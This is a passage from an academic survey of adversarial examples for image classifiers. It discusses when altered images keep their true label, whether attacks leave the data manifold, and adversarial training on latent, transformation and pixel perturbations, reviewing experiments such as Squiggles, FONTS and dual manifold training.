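The alternative is to ask people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, imagine an oracle that gives every image the label people would give it, or a "garbage" label if people could not identify it. Fazlija and colleagues similarly require that the most common human label stay the same while the classifier's prediction differs from it. They also require the original image to have exactly one correct label, which the classifier must predict. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified photograph untouched, or by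 changing the prediction from "dog" to "ball" on a photograph that shows both.

### Same class, close to the original, likely in the data

Papers on these attacks often conflate three properties of an altered image: it belongs to the same class as the original, it is close to the original, and it is the kind of image that the data would contain anyway. Five examples show how easily an image can have some of these properties but not others.

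| Altered image | Same class | Close to the original | Likely in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 5 that has drifted into a 6 | No | Often | Yes |
| A handwritten 6 turned upside down | No | No | Yes, as a 9 |
| A photograph turned 20 degrees, with black corners | Yes | In degrees, but not in pixels | No |
| A lemon recoloured blue | Yes | No | No |
| A face edited into another person's | Depends on the labels | No | Yes |

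A handwritten 5 becomes a 6 when its lower curve closes into a loop. If the curve is already nearly closed, changing a few pixels is enough. Every shape between the two also occurs in people's handwriting.

The blue lemon is the opposite case. People still recognise it as a lemon by its shape, but Definition 1 cannot determine its label if blue lemons never occur. If the colour shift had stopped at green, people might have taken it for a lime.

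Whether an altered image keeps its true label depends on the classifier's task. The edited face has a different true label for a system that identifies people, but may well keep the same one for the male-or-female classifier that Joshi and colleagues attacked.

Neither an altered image's realism nor its closeness to the original is enough to establish that it keeps its true label. The upside-down 6 is realistic but now looks like a 9, while the blue lemon is unrealistic but still a lemon. A tiny edit may change the class of the 5, even though a very large one leaves the lemon's class unchanged.

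### Recomputing the label after an attack

For artificial images, a program can work out the true label. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a dataset called Squiggles, in which the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers describes 300 waves that add up to the curve. The program computes 100 points along the curve, uses them to draw a 60-by-60-pixel image, and checks whether the line joining the points crosses itself. After an attack changes the code, the program repeats the check to label the altered image.

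Kindermans and Staats ran PGD on the latent codes with nine L2 budgets between 0.01875 and 4.8. The classifier, a ResNet-34, was right on 98.75% of unaltered images. At the most harmful budget, 0.075, it was still right on 94.8%, measured against the recomputed labels. Larger budgets reduced accuracy less because they changed the true label more often and made some curves easier to classify. If Kindermans and Staats had kept the original labels, they would have counted an attack as successful whenever a curve gained or lost a crossing and the classifier correctly changed its prediction.

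The paper graphs the share of images that kept their true label, which falls as the budget grows, but doesn't state the values. In a related measurement, Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image was from the true boundary between the classes by steering the codes with the gradients of a second network, trained on a different family of curves. The smallest budget in that measurement changed the true label of about 6% of images, which gives a rough starting point of 94% for the graph.

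The images that fooled the classifier without changing their computed label often look ambiguous to people, because a crossing can be too tight to see at this resolution. These are errors according to the program's exact labels, but a person might have made them too.

### How limits on the attack fail

**Small latent budgets.** Some images start right next to the true boundary, so no fixed budget is small enough to keep every image in its class. For example, 6% of the curves changed class under the smallest budget. Attacks also tend to succeed on images whose labels are most in doubt. Kindermans and Staats found that the images the classifier got wrong under their latent attack were closer to the true boundary than typical images. The proportion of all attacked images that changed class may therefore understate the proportion among apparent successes.

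**Class-specific generators.** A decoder trained only on sevens learns which shapes sevens take, but Definition 1 asks how that compares with the other digits. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{p(\tilde{x} \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\tilde{x} \mid y')\, p(y')}.$$

The decoder for class $y$ approximates only $p(\tilde{x} \mid y)$. Suppose sevens and ones are equally common, and 0.1% of sevens but 1% of ones are plain slanted strokes. The decoder for sevens can draw such a stroke, but the correct label is 1, because the stroke is ten times as likely to be a one as a seven. Kindermans and Staats object that the method of Stutz and colleagues assumes the classes lie on separate manifolds, although some handwritten sevens and ones are indistinguishable.

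Limiting rotation to 30 degrees prevents a 6 from becoming a 9, but a range that preserves the true label for one class may not preserve it for another. The FONTS dataset of Stutz and colleagues contains both H and I and includes rotations of up to 90 degrees, and an H turned on its side looks like an I with serifs. The hue attack of Hosseini and Poovendran allows any hue, which rarely matters for a car but would matter a great deal when classifying traffic lights.

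**Limits on a perceptual distance.** Tramèr and colleagues prove that no distance limit can perfectly protect an image's label unless someone has already solved the classification problem. This includes a limit on LPIPS, which seems a natural choice because it follows human judgement better than pixel norms do. The paper calls a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. A new 5, for instance, would always be nearer to the stored 5 than to any other stored digit.

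Alignment is a demanding condition, and a cautious LPIPS limit can prevent most changes of class without it. However, such a limit also rules out harmless changes. If a tiny edit turns one 5 into a 6, a limit strict enough to prevent that edit will also exclude much larger edits that leave other digits easy to recognize.

A more elaborate limit on a network's internal features has the same weakness. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, by Xu, Tao and Zhang, gives every neuron in a chosen layer its own range. If a neuron's value for the original image is higher than for 60% of the training images, a limit of 10% keeps it between the 50th and 70th percentiles. The ranges are separate because the same numerical change can matter a lot for one neuron and hardly at all for another. The rule still only limits the distance from the original and doesn't take the class into account.

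### Face edits that change the person

A face verification system, for example, compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition alters one photograph until the system outputs "different people". That output is correct if the alteration has turned the face into someone else's.

In *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Liang and Chen found that when either of two published attacks, GFLM and AdvFaces, fooled the system, the real label of the face had changed as well. GFLM moves facial landmarks, and AdvFaces uses a generative network to make small changes to the most distinctive parts of the face.

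The observation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because Zhou and colleagues give no count and do not say who judged the faces. They also conclude that neither attack produces changes that are merely imperceptible, which confuses whether a change is visible with whether it changes the person's identity. A visible change to someone's nose need not make them a different person. Their own replacement attack, which changes the latent code, has a similar flaw, since by their account it inevitably produces some faces notably different from the originals.

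### Classifiers that keep their answer when the class has changed

A classifier can also fail by not reacting to a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image $x^*$ an invariance-based adversarial example if the change is within the budget and

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne \text{garbage},$$

where $O$ is the oracle. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to ignore small changes still answer 3.

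To make such images automatically, the attack takes digits from other classes, shifts and rotates them slightly to line up with the original, and picks the closest match. The difference between the two images shows which pixels to change. One version limits the number of changed pixels by sorting the differences into clusters and applying only some of them. The attack never uses a classifier. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

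Forty people then labelled the results. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change of class when at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit, and the table gives the share of machine-made images that met this standard. The last two columns cover images whose most common human label had changed. They show how often people agreed with each of two networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

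| Limit on the change | Changed class according to people (%) | Undefended network agreed (%) | Adversarially trained network agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 55 | 80 | 56 |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21 | 33 | 0 |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37 | 51 | 16 |

The agreement figures for the L-infinity attacks come from a few dozen images at most, and only the middle row is within the defended network's training budget. Still, the undefended network did better in every row. In further tests, training with larger budgets reduced agreement with people.

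Even a correct proof that a network will keep an image's original label doesn't guarantee the right answer if the permitted change can turn one digit into another. One network was proven to give the original test label to at least 87% of digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave that label to 96% of the 100 machine-made images within that limit, but its label matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-made images, its label matched people's on 12%.

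Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial dataset to explain how a classifier can ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary test images. A variable $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and each input has a feature $x_1 = z/2$ that determines the true label. A second feature $x_2$ equals $z$ in nearly every training and test example, but only because the people who collected the data left out the unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is accurate and withstands any L-infinity change of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's prediction.

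The number of bright pixels in a digit may play the role of $x_2$ on MNIST. In that dataset, it is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 does not remove that clue, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8.

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the customary 8/255 for colour photographs, so these results do not show that ordinary adversarial training has the same fault. But the customary budget is not far below the size of change that can affect how people label an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which patterned noise of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. L2 budgets have a separate problem with small objects. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of 19 in L2, while random noise of the same L2 size is invisible.

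Training against semantic attacks carries the same risk. A classifier trained to ignore all changes in hue will confuse limes with lemons when only colour distinguishes them in the picture.

### What human studies measure

Asking people is the most direct safeguard, but what their answers show depends on the question. Tramèr and colleagues asked which digit an image showed, as did Song and colleagues for generated digits. Xu and colleagues instead tested whether people could quickly tell altered images from unaltered ones. They report that people could not easily do so even at an attack success rate of 95%. This is evidence that the images look unaltered, but it does not directly test whether they keep their true label.

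The study by Fazlija and colleagues is closer to a test of whether the images look like they came from the dataset. Participants saw one image at a time and did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. The standard was ImageNet as it is, including its images with odd lighting or low resolution, so an altered image could pass without looking like a good photograph.

Fazlija and colleagues' procedure would also suit a study of labels. In their first experiment, 38 of 128 recruits failed a check of colour vision, comprehension or attention, and excluding them kept their answers from adding noise. The researchers also use a statistical test that requires evidence of similarity, because finding no significant difference between real and altered images in a small study may only mean that it collected too few ratings.

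The definition requires the label to survive, but the participants never named what they saw. The study therefore doesn't show how far the reported success rates would fall without the images that had changed class. The drop could be largest for ACA, whose loose versions of the original scene often show the main object abstractly.

The corrected success rate is the original rate multiplied by the share of successful images that kept their label. This correction would remove 13.4% of the apparent successes against one of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked with generated digits, but there is no good reason to apply that figure to edited photographs.

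Many papers report no data that could be used for this correction. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers that introduced the hue attack and the face-attribute edits did not evaluate image quality. Expense may be one reason, since a study like theirs costs about £215 per attack. They tried GPT-4o as a substitute, for at most about $4.90 per attack, and again asked only whether images looked modified. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Such a model could be asked to name the object instead, but it is also an image classifier, so an attack made for another network may fool it too.

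## Whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold

When a classifier mislabels an altered image whose true label hasn't changed, the image may lie off the data manifold, in a region that training didn't cover, or on the manifold, in a region that the classifier has learned badly. More training images of the usual kind should help with images on the manifold, but may do little for images off it.

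### The off-manifold argument

Natural images are assumed to lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. The usual explanation of additive attacks is that they move images off this manifold, where the classifier has no training data. A classifier can therefore be accurate on natural images but wrong on images very close to them.

Images of only two pixels are enough to show how. Suppose that every positive image is (1, 0) and every negative image is (−1, 0), so that all the data lie on the line where the second pixel is 0. The classifier computes the score $x_1 + 10x_2$ and answers by its sign, which is right for all the data. Along the data line, the image (1, 0) has to move a full unit to reach the boundary. In the plane, its distance from the boundary is only

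$$\frac{|1 + 10 \cdot 0|}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.0995.$$

The shortest route ends near (0.990, −0.099). It leaves the data line at an angle of 84 degrees, and almost all of the movement is in the second pixel, which never varies in the data.

Since $x_2$ is 0 in every training image, its weight has no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value of 10. A penalty on large weights would shrink it and fix this particular classifier. The argument therefore covers only the constraints that come from the training data, and a training method can add others.

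According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the decision boundaries of real classifiers tilt relative to the data manifold and pass close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. They offered this as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, which relies on the linearity of networks.

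### Pixel attacks on letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues used FONTS, their dataset of letters generated by a known process, to check whether pixel attacks leave the manifold. They ran PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image the process could have produced with the same letter and typeface. The search almost always returned the original image. The distance from the attacked image to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost at right angles to the manifold.

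They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold around each digit by a flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours.

This is good evidence that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but it only weakly supports the idea that they succeed because they leave it. For a given letter and typeface, the FONTS manifold has only six dimensions (two shifts, two shears, a scale and an angle), while the images have 784 pixels. On average, less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie along the manifold, so even harmless noise would leave it at an angle of about 85 degrees.

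Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect attacks that follow the gradient to leave the manifold at right angles. If training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near an image, a small step along the manifold does not change the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the manifold and must point straight off it. The assumption of equally low loss is strong, because if it held around every image, there would be no adversarial examples nearby on the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues found some.

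In their other, more informative experiment, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one by perturbing either the pixels or the latent code. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of the latent-code attack, which stays on the manifold, fell. The success rate of the pixel attack barely changed, except for networks trained against such attacks. The off-manifold argument implies this result, because the extra training images lie on the manifold and add no constraint elsewhere.

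The size of the perturbation budget could partly explain the flat result. Nearly 100% of pixel attacks succeeded against networks made only of fully connected layers, whatever the networks' test error, and a success rate so close to its maximum cannot show a difference between them. Stutz and colleagues avoided this problem on CelebA, a set of face photographs, by also measuring how large the perturbations had to be, and they reached the same conclusion.

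The result bears on a dispute about whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that they must, using artificial data in which each point has two features and a label of 1 or −1. The first feature equals the label with a probability of, for example, 0.9, and the second comes from a bell curve centred on 3 times the label. An attacker who can shift the second feature by 6 can turn the point (−1, 3), whose label is almost certainly 1, into (−1, −3). Stutz and colleagues object that the new point's most probable label is −1. By their definition, a classifier that answers −1 is correct, so the example does not establish a conflict. They add that other definitions may lead to a different conclusion.

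### Average error and worst-case error on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization", meaning the ability to classify new images from the same source. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have come from that source, so misclassifying it is an ordinary test error.

That is true of each image, but test error and the success rate of an on-manifold attack measure different things. Test error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, while the attack's success rate is the share of images that have an error somewhere nearby. A small set of errors can be near almost every image.

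Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied on-manifold errors in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), using data that lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class. The geometry of a sphere illustrates how much average and worst-case error can differ. If a classifier is wrong only on a round cap covering 0.1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1, then in three dimensions a point on the equator is about 1.37 from the cap.

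Suppose the data are spread uniformly over a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and a classifier's errors fill a single cap covering 0.1% of the surface. Almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, so the cap must extend to within about 0.1 of the equator to cover that much. An attacker who moves points by up to 0.1 without leaving the sphere succeeds on about half of them, and one who moves them by up to 0.2 succeeds on about 99.9%, while test error remains 0.1%. A single cap is the best case for the classifier, because errors covering the same area in any other arrangement would be near at least as many points.

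The effect depends heavily on dimension. In 40 dimensions, which is closer to what Pope and colleagues estimated for photographs, a point on the equator is about 0.48 from the cap. Average and worst-case error should therefore be more closely linked on low-dimensional manifolds. Stutz and colleagues found their clearest relationship on such manifolds, which had six dimensions for letters in FONTS and ten latent dimensions for digits. Their result may not hold on manifolds with many more dimensions.

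The claim also assumes that the data could contain every image on the manifold. *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, each class occupies only part of a surface, the classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart, and the attacker can move an image by less than $\lambda$, so the attacker cannot reach another class. If the classifier is right about every image the data can contain, any adversarial example must lie in the gaps between classes, even if it stays on the surface. No test set would include such an image, so a classifier could have zero test error and still fail under on-manifold attacks.

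Chen and Liu also build a classifier that fails off the surface. It multiplies an ordinary score, positive for one class and negative for the other, by

$$\phi(x) = \frac{r - \mathrm{dist}(x, G)}{r + \mathrm{dist}(x, G)},$$

where $G$ is the classifier's own approximation of the surface. Once an image is more than $r$ away from $G$, the factor $\phi$ turns negative and reverses the answer. They use this model to explain why images made against an inaccurate surrogate can still fool an accurate target. The construction proves that such failures are possible, but it doesn't establish that trained networks fail in this way.

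### Latent attacks with an exact generator

On Squiggles, a dataset of curves that a program draws and labels, the best latent attack of Kindermans and Staats raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%. Worst-case error on the manifold was thus higher than average error, but the gap was far smaller than in the extreme case of the high-dimensional sphere.

The reason appears to be that the errors cluster around the true class boundary, where they are close to few other images. Kindermans and Staats estimated that 53% of the curves that the classifier got wrong without any attack were within 0.01875 of that boundary in latent space, compared with 6% of all curves. On the high-dimensional sphere, by contrast, the errors are close to everything.

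The pixel attack, by contrast, reduced accuracy to 12.86% with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see. It succeeded on easy and difficult curves alike. Kindermans and Staats are confident that nearly all of these adversarial images lie off the manifold, because they know the process that generates the data.

The 5.2% error rate under the latent attack is a lower bound on the classifier's true worst-case error rate on the manifold. It is probably too low, because the attack wastes some attempts by pushing curves across the true boundary. An attack that searched only among codes that keep the true label, or chose the best budget for each curve, could find more errors.

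Kindermans and Staats also made the training data cover the space around the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel of the training images. The noise has a typical L2 length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack's budget, so an attacked image is well inside the region that the training images now cover. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves.

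This is the most direct support for the off-manifold argument, since filling the gap in the training data removed most of the weakness. But Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise of this kind works much less well on photographs. They trained on 66 million curves, about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet, each with an exact label. With 32,758 curves, the same network reached only 89.35% accuracy on unaltered images.

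### Latent attacks with a learned generator

Xiao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about errors on the manifold. They used PGD to attack ordinary and PGD-trained networks, changing either the pixels or the latent code of a conditional VAE, a kind of autoencoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
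| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Against pixel PGD | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel PGD | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26 | 7.31 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Against pixel PGD | 50.85 | 27.27 | 4.18 |

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has 50.18% accuracy under the attack it was trained on but only 8.51% under the latent attack. Robustness to pixel noise evidently does not carry over to changes in the latent code. Xiao and colleagues also claim that on-manifold examples have higher attack rates than off-manifold ones, but the table cannot support this because latent and pixel budgets are not comparable.

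Reconstruction is a second problem. Xiao and colleagues say their VAE did not model CIFAR-10 well and a small change to the latent code blurred the image. The accuracies for unaltered images were measured on the original photographs, not their reconstructions, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall from 80.72% to 8.51% comes from the autoencoder alone. Even a network trained on these latent attacks kept only 26.66% accuracy, which suggests that many of the images had lost information the classifier needed.

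Several differences could explain why the latent attack succeeded here and mostly failed on Squiggles. The Squiggles generator is exact, but the VAE can produce images that no camera would capture. Kindermans and Staats recomputed the labels, whereas Xiao and colleagues relied on the conditional generator to preserve them. The Squiggles network was trained on over a thousand times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains.

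The paper also includes ImageNet figures, made with StyleGAN instead of the VAE. Its appendix presents them as results of Lin and colleagues' training method, so they should not count as an independent replication of that earlier work.

### Equal-sized changes along common and rare directions

The eigenvector attack of Xiao and colleagues avoids both the mismatch in budgets and the blurry reconstructions. With the same L2 budget, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy when the attack was restricted to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, and 22% when it was restricted to the 500 in which they vary least. When the attack could use any direction, accuracy fell to 5.27%. This is evidence against a simple version of the off-manifold argument, because the network was more vulnerable in the directions in which images vary most, whereas the classifier in the two-pixel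 example was ten times as sensitive in the direction that never varied.

However, the manifold probably has far fewer than 500 dimensions, so an attack along the top 500 directions could still be mostly off-manifold. The experiment compares common patterns of variation with rare ones, which is related to, but not the same as, comparing on-manifold directions with off-manifold ones.

For the adversarially trained network, the text reports 58.74% accuracy under an attack along the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% along the top 1,000. This contradicts the heading above it, which states that on-manifold attacks do more harm, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

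A larger inconsistency is that the paper reports lower accuracy under an attack restricted to 1,000 directions than under unrestricted PGD (73.22%). A restricted attack cannot do more harm than the best unrestricted attack of the same size, so either the budgets differed or one of the attacks worked poorly. Of these results, only the one for the ordinary network deserves much weight.

### Why attacks on Gaussian data favour rare directions

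To explain their results, Xiao and colleagues analyse data for which everything can be worked out exactly. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the two clouds have opposite centres and the same shape. The model learns the centre and the variance $\lambda_i$ in each direction, and its loss measures how improbable a point is under the cloud of its own class. If the attacker can move along any direction, the attack raises the average loss by

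$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[ \left( 1 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i - 1} \right)^2 - 1 \right],$$

where $L$ is a penalty on the size of the perturbation, so a larger $L$ corresponds to a smaller budget. With $L$ at 10, a direction with variance 1 contributes about 0.12 to the sum (after halving) and a direction with variance 0.2 contributes 1.5. The attacker gains most by moving in directions in which the data hardly vary, because even a small move there makes a point very improbable.

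Adversarial training responds to this. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, the best defence is to act as if the data varied more than they do. It multiplies a variance of $\lambda_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \frac{1}{4}}.$$

With $L$ again at 10, the factor is 1.87 for a variance of 0.2 and 1.19 for a variance of 1, so the defence changes the model much more in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. Xiao and colleagues offer this as the reason networks trained against pixel attacks do badly under latent ones. They found a similar pattern in real networks, where images attacked against a PGD-trained network had extra variance in the rarest directions but not in the most common ones.

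An important limitation of the theory is that a higher loss in this model need not mean a wrong answer. If both classes have the same centre along some direction, moving a point that way makes it less probable but brings it no closer to the other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same however far the point moves.

The theory predicts that attacks along rare directions raise the loss most, but in the eigenvector experiment, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made more mistakes under attacks along common ones. This may be because the features that separate the classes lie mostly along common directions, which would make the network's answers easier to change there.

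### Moves that combine both directions

An attacker can combine moves along the manifold with moves straight off it. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ask whether a classifier that is safe against each kind of move separately is also safe against combinations of the two. They define the in-manifold risk $R_{in}(\epsilon)$ as the share of points that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them up to $\epsilon$ along the manifold. The normal risk $R_{nor}(\epsilon)$ is the corresponding share for moves at right angles to the manifold, and the total risk $R_{adv}(\epsilon)$ is the share for moves in any direction.

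The total cannot be smaller than either partial risk, because the unrestricted attacker has all the same moves available. For an upper bound, Zhang and colleagues prove that for a smooth manifold and a small enough $\epsilon$,

$$R_{adv}(\epsilon) \le R_{std} + R_{nor}(\epsilon) + R_{in}(2\epsilon) + R_{near}(\epsilon).$$

Here $R_{std}$ is the ordinary error rate. The last term counts points that are safe from perturbations both along the manifold and perpendicular to it, but that have a neighbour on the manifold within $2\epsilon$ that is vulnerable to a perpendicular perturbation.

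The proof projects the attacked point back onto the manifold. Suppose an attack moves a point $x$ on the manifold by up to $\epsilon$ to a misclassified point $x'$, and let $x''$ be the point of the manifold closest to $x'$. Since $x''$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x'$, it is at most $2\epsilon$ from $x$. If the classifier is wrong at $x''$, the in-manifold risk counts this error. Otherwise, its prediction changes between $x''$ and $x'$, so $x''$ is a neighbour of $x$ that is vulnerable to a move straight off the manifold.

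Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the last term is as large as possible. The data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and every point has the same label. The classifier is correct in a band on both sides of the segment. The band is wide almost everywhere, but at $n$ narrow notches its edge comes within $\epsilon/2$ of the segment.

Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1 and $n$ be 100. The notches together cover 1% of the segment, so moves straight off the segment succeed for only 1% of points, and moves along it never succeed. But every point is within about 0.005 of a notch, so a diagonal move of just over 0.05, slightly sideways and then out through the notch, gets any point on the segment misclassified, which makes the total risk 100%.

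The paper's abstract describes this as a case in which both partial risks are zero. In fact, the normal risk is $1/n$, which can be made arbitrarily small but is never zero. Another result in the paper shows that if the normal risk were exactly zero, the total risk could not exceed $R_{std} + R_{in}(2\epsilon)$. A test with a few thousand images could easily miss a normal risk of one in a million, so a measured normal risk of zero does not guarantee this bound.

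The paper's experiments confirm the bound on simple shapes but provide little evidence about images. In one experiment, the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the label depends on which side of the vertical axis a point is on. With a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network had a total risk of 0.198, below the upper bound of 0.451.

A perfect classifier would have almost the same risk, because 19.4% of the circle is close enough to the axis for the attacker to push a point across it. Nearly all of the measured risk therefore comes from points that crossed the axis, which an image study would exclude because their true label has changed.

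### Adding pixels without changing the manifold

If the weakness lies off the manifold, it should grow when the space around the manifold grows. Kindermans and Staats tested this by drawing the same kind of curves at 120 by 120 pixels instead of 60 by 60, which quadruples the number of pixels without changing the latent code.

Quadrupling the number of pixels made latent attacks less effective but left the ordinary network more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Accuracy on unaltered curves rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. Training with noise still helped against pixel attacks, but less than before. With four times as many pixels, an attack needs twice the L2 budget to change each pixel by the same amount. At that doubled budget of 0.30, the noise-trained network kept 88.52% accuracy, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution.

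*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the same trend more generally, finding that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values increases. It also finds that forcing a particular wrong answer takes only slightly more perturbation than causing any mistake, and that this difference shrinks with more input values. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the design of neural networks. The Squiggles experiment does not settle this either, because enlarging the image also changes the network's computation.

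*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues for looking at the "PM dimension" rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. It says the PM dimension correlates directly with robustness and can be reduced by other training methods. It also argues that leaving the data manifold doesn't fully explain adversarial examples, since Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. This is correct, but leaving the manifold may still explain most of them, as it appears to on Squiggles.

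## Training against manifold and transformation attacks

Any attack fast enough to run during training can be used for adversarial training. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues stays the same, except that the inner search changes a latent code, an angle or a colour instead of the pixels. In practice, the search may not find changes close to the worst case, and the network may later face changes that the search never tried.

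### Training on latent perturbations

Stutz and colleagues encode each training image $x_n$ as a latent code $z_n$ and solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\|u\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_n + u)), y_n\big).$$

Their aim was more to improve accuracy on ordinary images than to protect against an attacker. If an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data could contain, training on it amounts to adding an unusually hard training example. The inner search finds such examples even if random sampling would seldom produce them.

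On FONTS, a dataset of artificial letters made by Stutz and colleagues, this training lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The improvement remained when they replaced the exact generator with a VAE-GAN trained on the letters. It was smaller on the handwritten digits of EMNIST, and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and the CelebA faces. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the generators, which imitate clothes and faces less well than letters, so the classifier trains on images unlike the real ones.

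A defender who knows some harmless transformations can do without the generator. Stutz and colleagues also trained on

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\|t\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_n; t)), y_n\big),$$

where $t$ holds six numbers for shifts, shears, scale and rotation. On FONTS this is the same as latent training, because these six numbers are what the generator varies. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST it brought back the gain that the poor generators had lost, and it did better than applying the same transformations at random. A short list of transformations known to be harmless can evidently be worth more than a mediocre generator.

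Training against pixel noise, by contrast, lowered accuracy. On FONTS, a network trained this way needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns on top of the actual task. They also found that mixing pixel and latent attacks during training traded some robustness to pixel noise for better accuracy.

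### Adding a pixel term to the latent term

Latent training alone is unlikely to stop pixel attacks. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel was 0 in all the data, and the classifier was fragile because it put a large weight on that pixel. A latent attack that stays on the data line keeps the second pixel at 0, so training against it does not change that weight.

Lin and colleagues therefore train on both kinds of attack at once. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, solves

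$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i) + d), y_i\big) + \max_{\|u\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i + u)), y_i\big) \Big\},$$

where $w_i$ is the StyleGAN code of training image $i$. The first term is ordinary adversarial training and the second is the latent objective of Stutz and colleagues. In each update, the method makes one pixel-attacked and one latent-attacked version of every image and trains on both.

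The experiments use On-Manifold ImageNet, which replaces every photograph with a StyleGAN reconstruction. The pixel budget is 4/255 and the latent budget is 0.02.

The meaning of the latent budget is slightly unclear because the preprint by Lin and colleagues describes codes in StyleGAN's ordinary style space, while the published version describes an extended space in which photographs are easier to reproduce. Both versions report the same accuracies.

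The table gives accuracy in per cent for five ResNet-50 networks. Training used five steps of each attack, except in the third row, where it used a single latent step. Testing used 50 steps.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
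| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Latent training gives almost no protection from pixel attacks, as in the two-pixel example, while pixel training gives a little protection from latent attacks. The dual network has most of the benefits of both and is more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary or pixel-trained network. Its latent robustness is seven points lower than the latent-trained network's, and its pixel robustness is one point lower than the pixel-trained network's. The gap in pixel robustness widens to 2.1 points when an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three pixel attacks that Lin and colleagues tried.

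Training against the weaker, one-step latent attack produced the most accurate network on unaltered images. A weaker attack may therefore be best when accuracy on such images is the only goal, although this is based on a single comparison.

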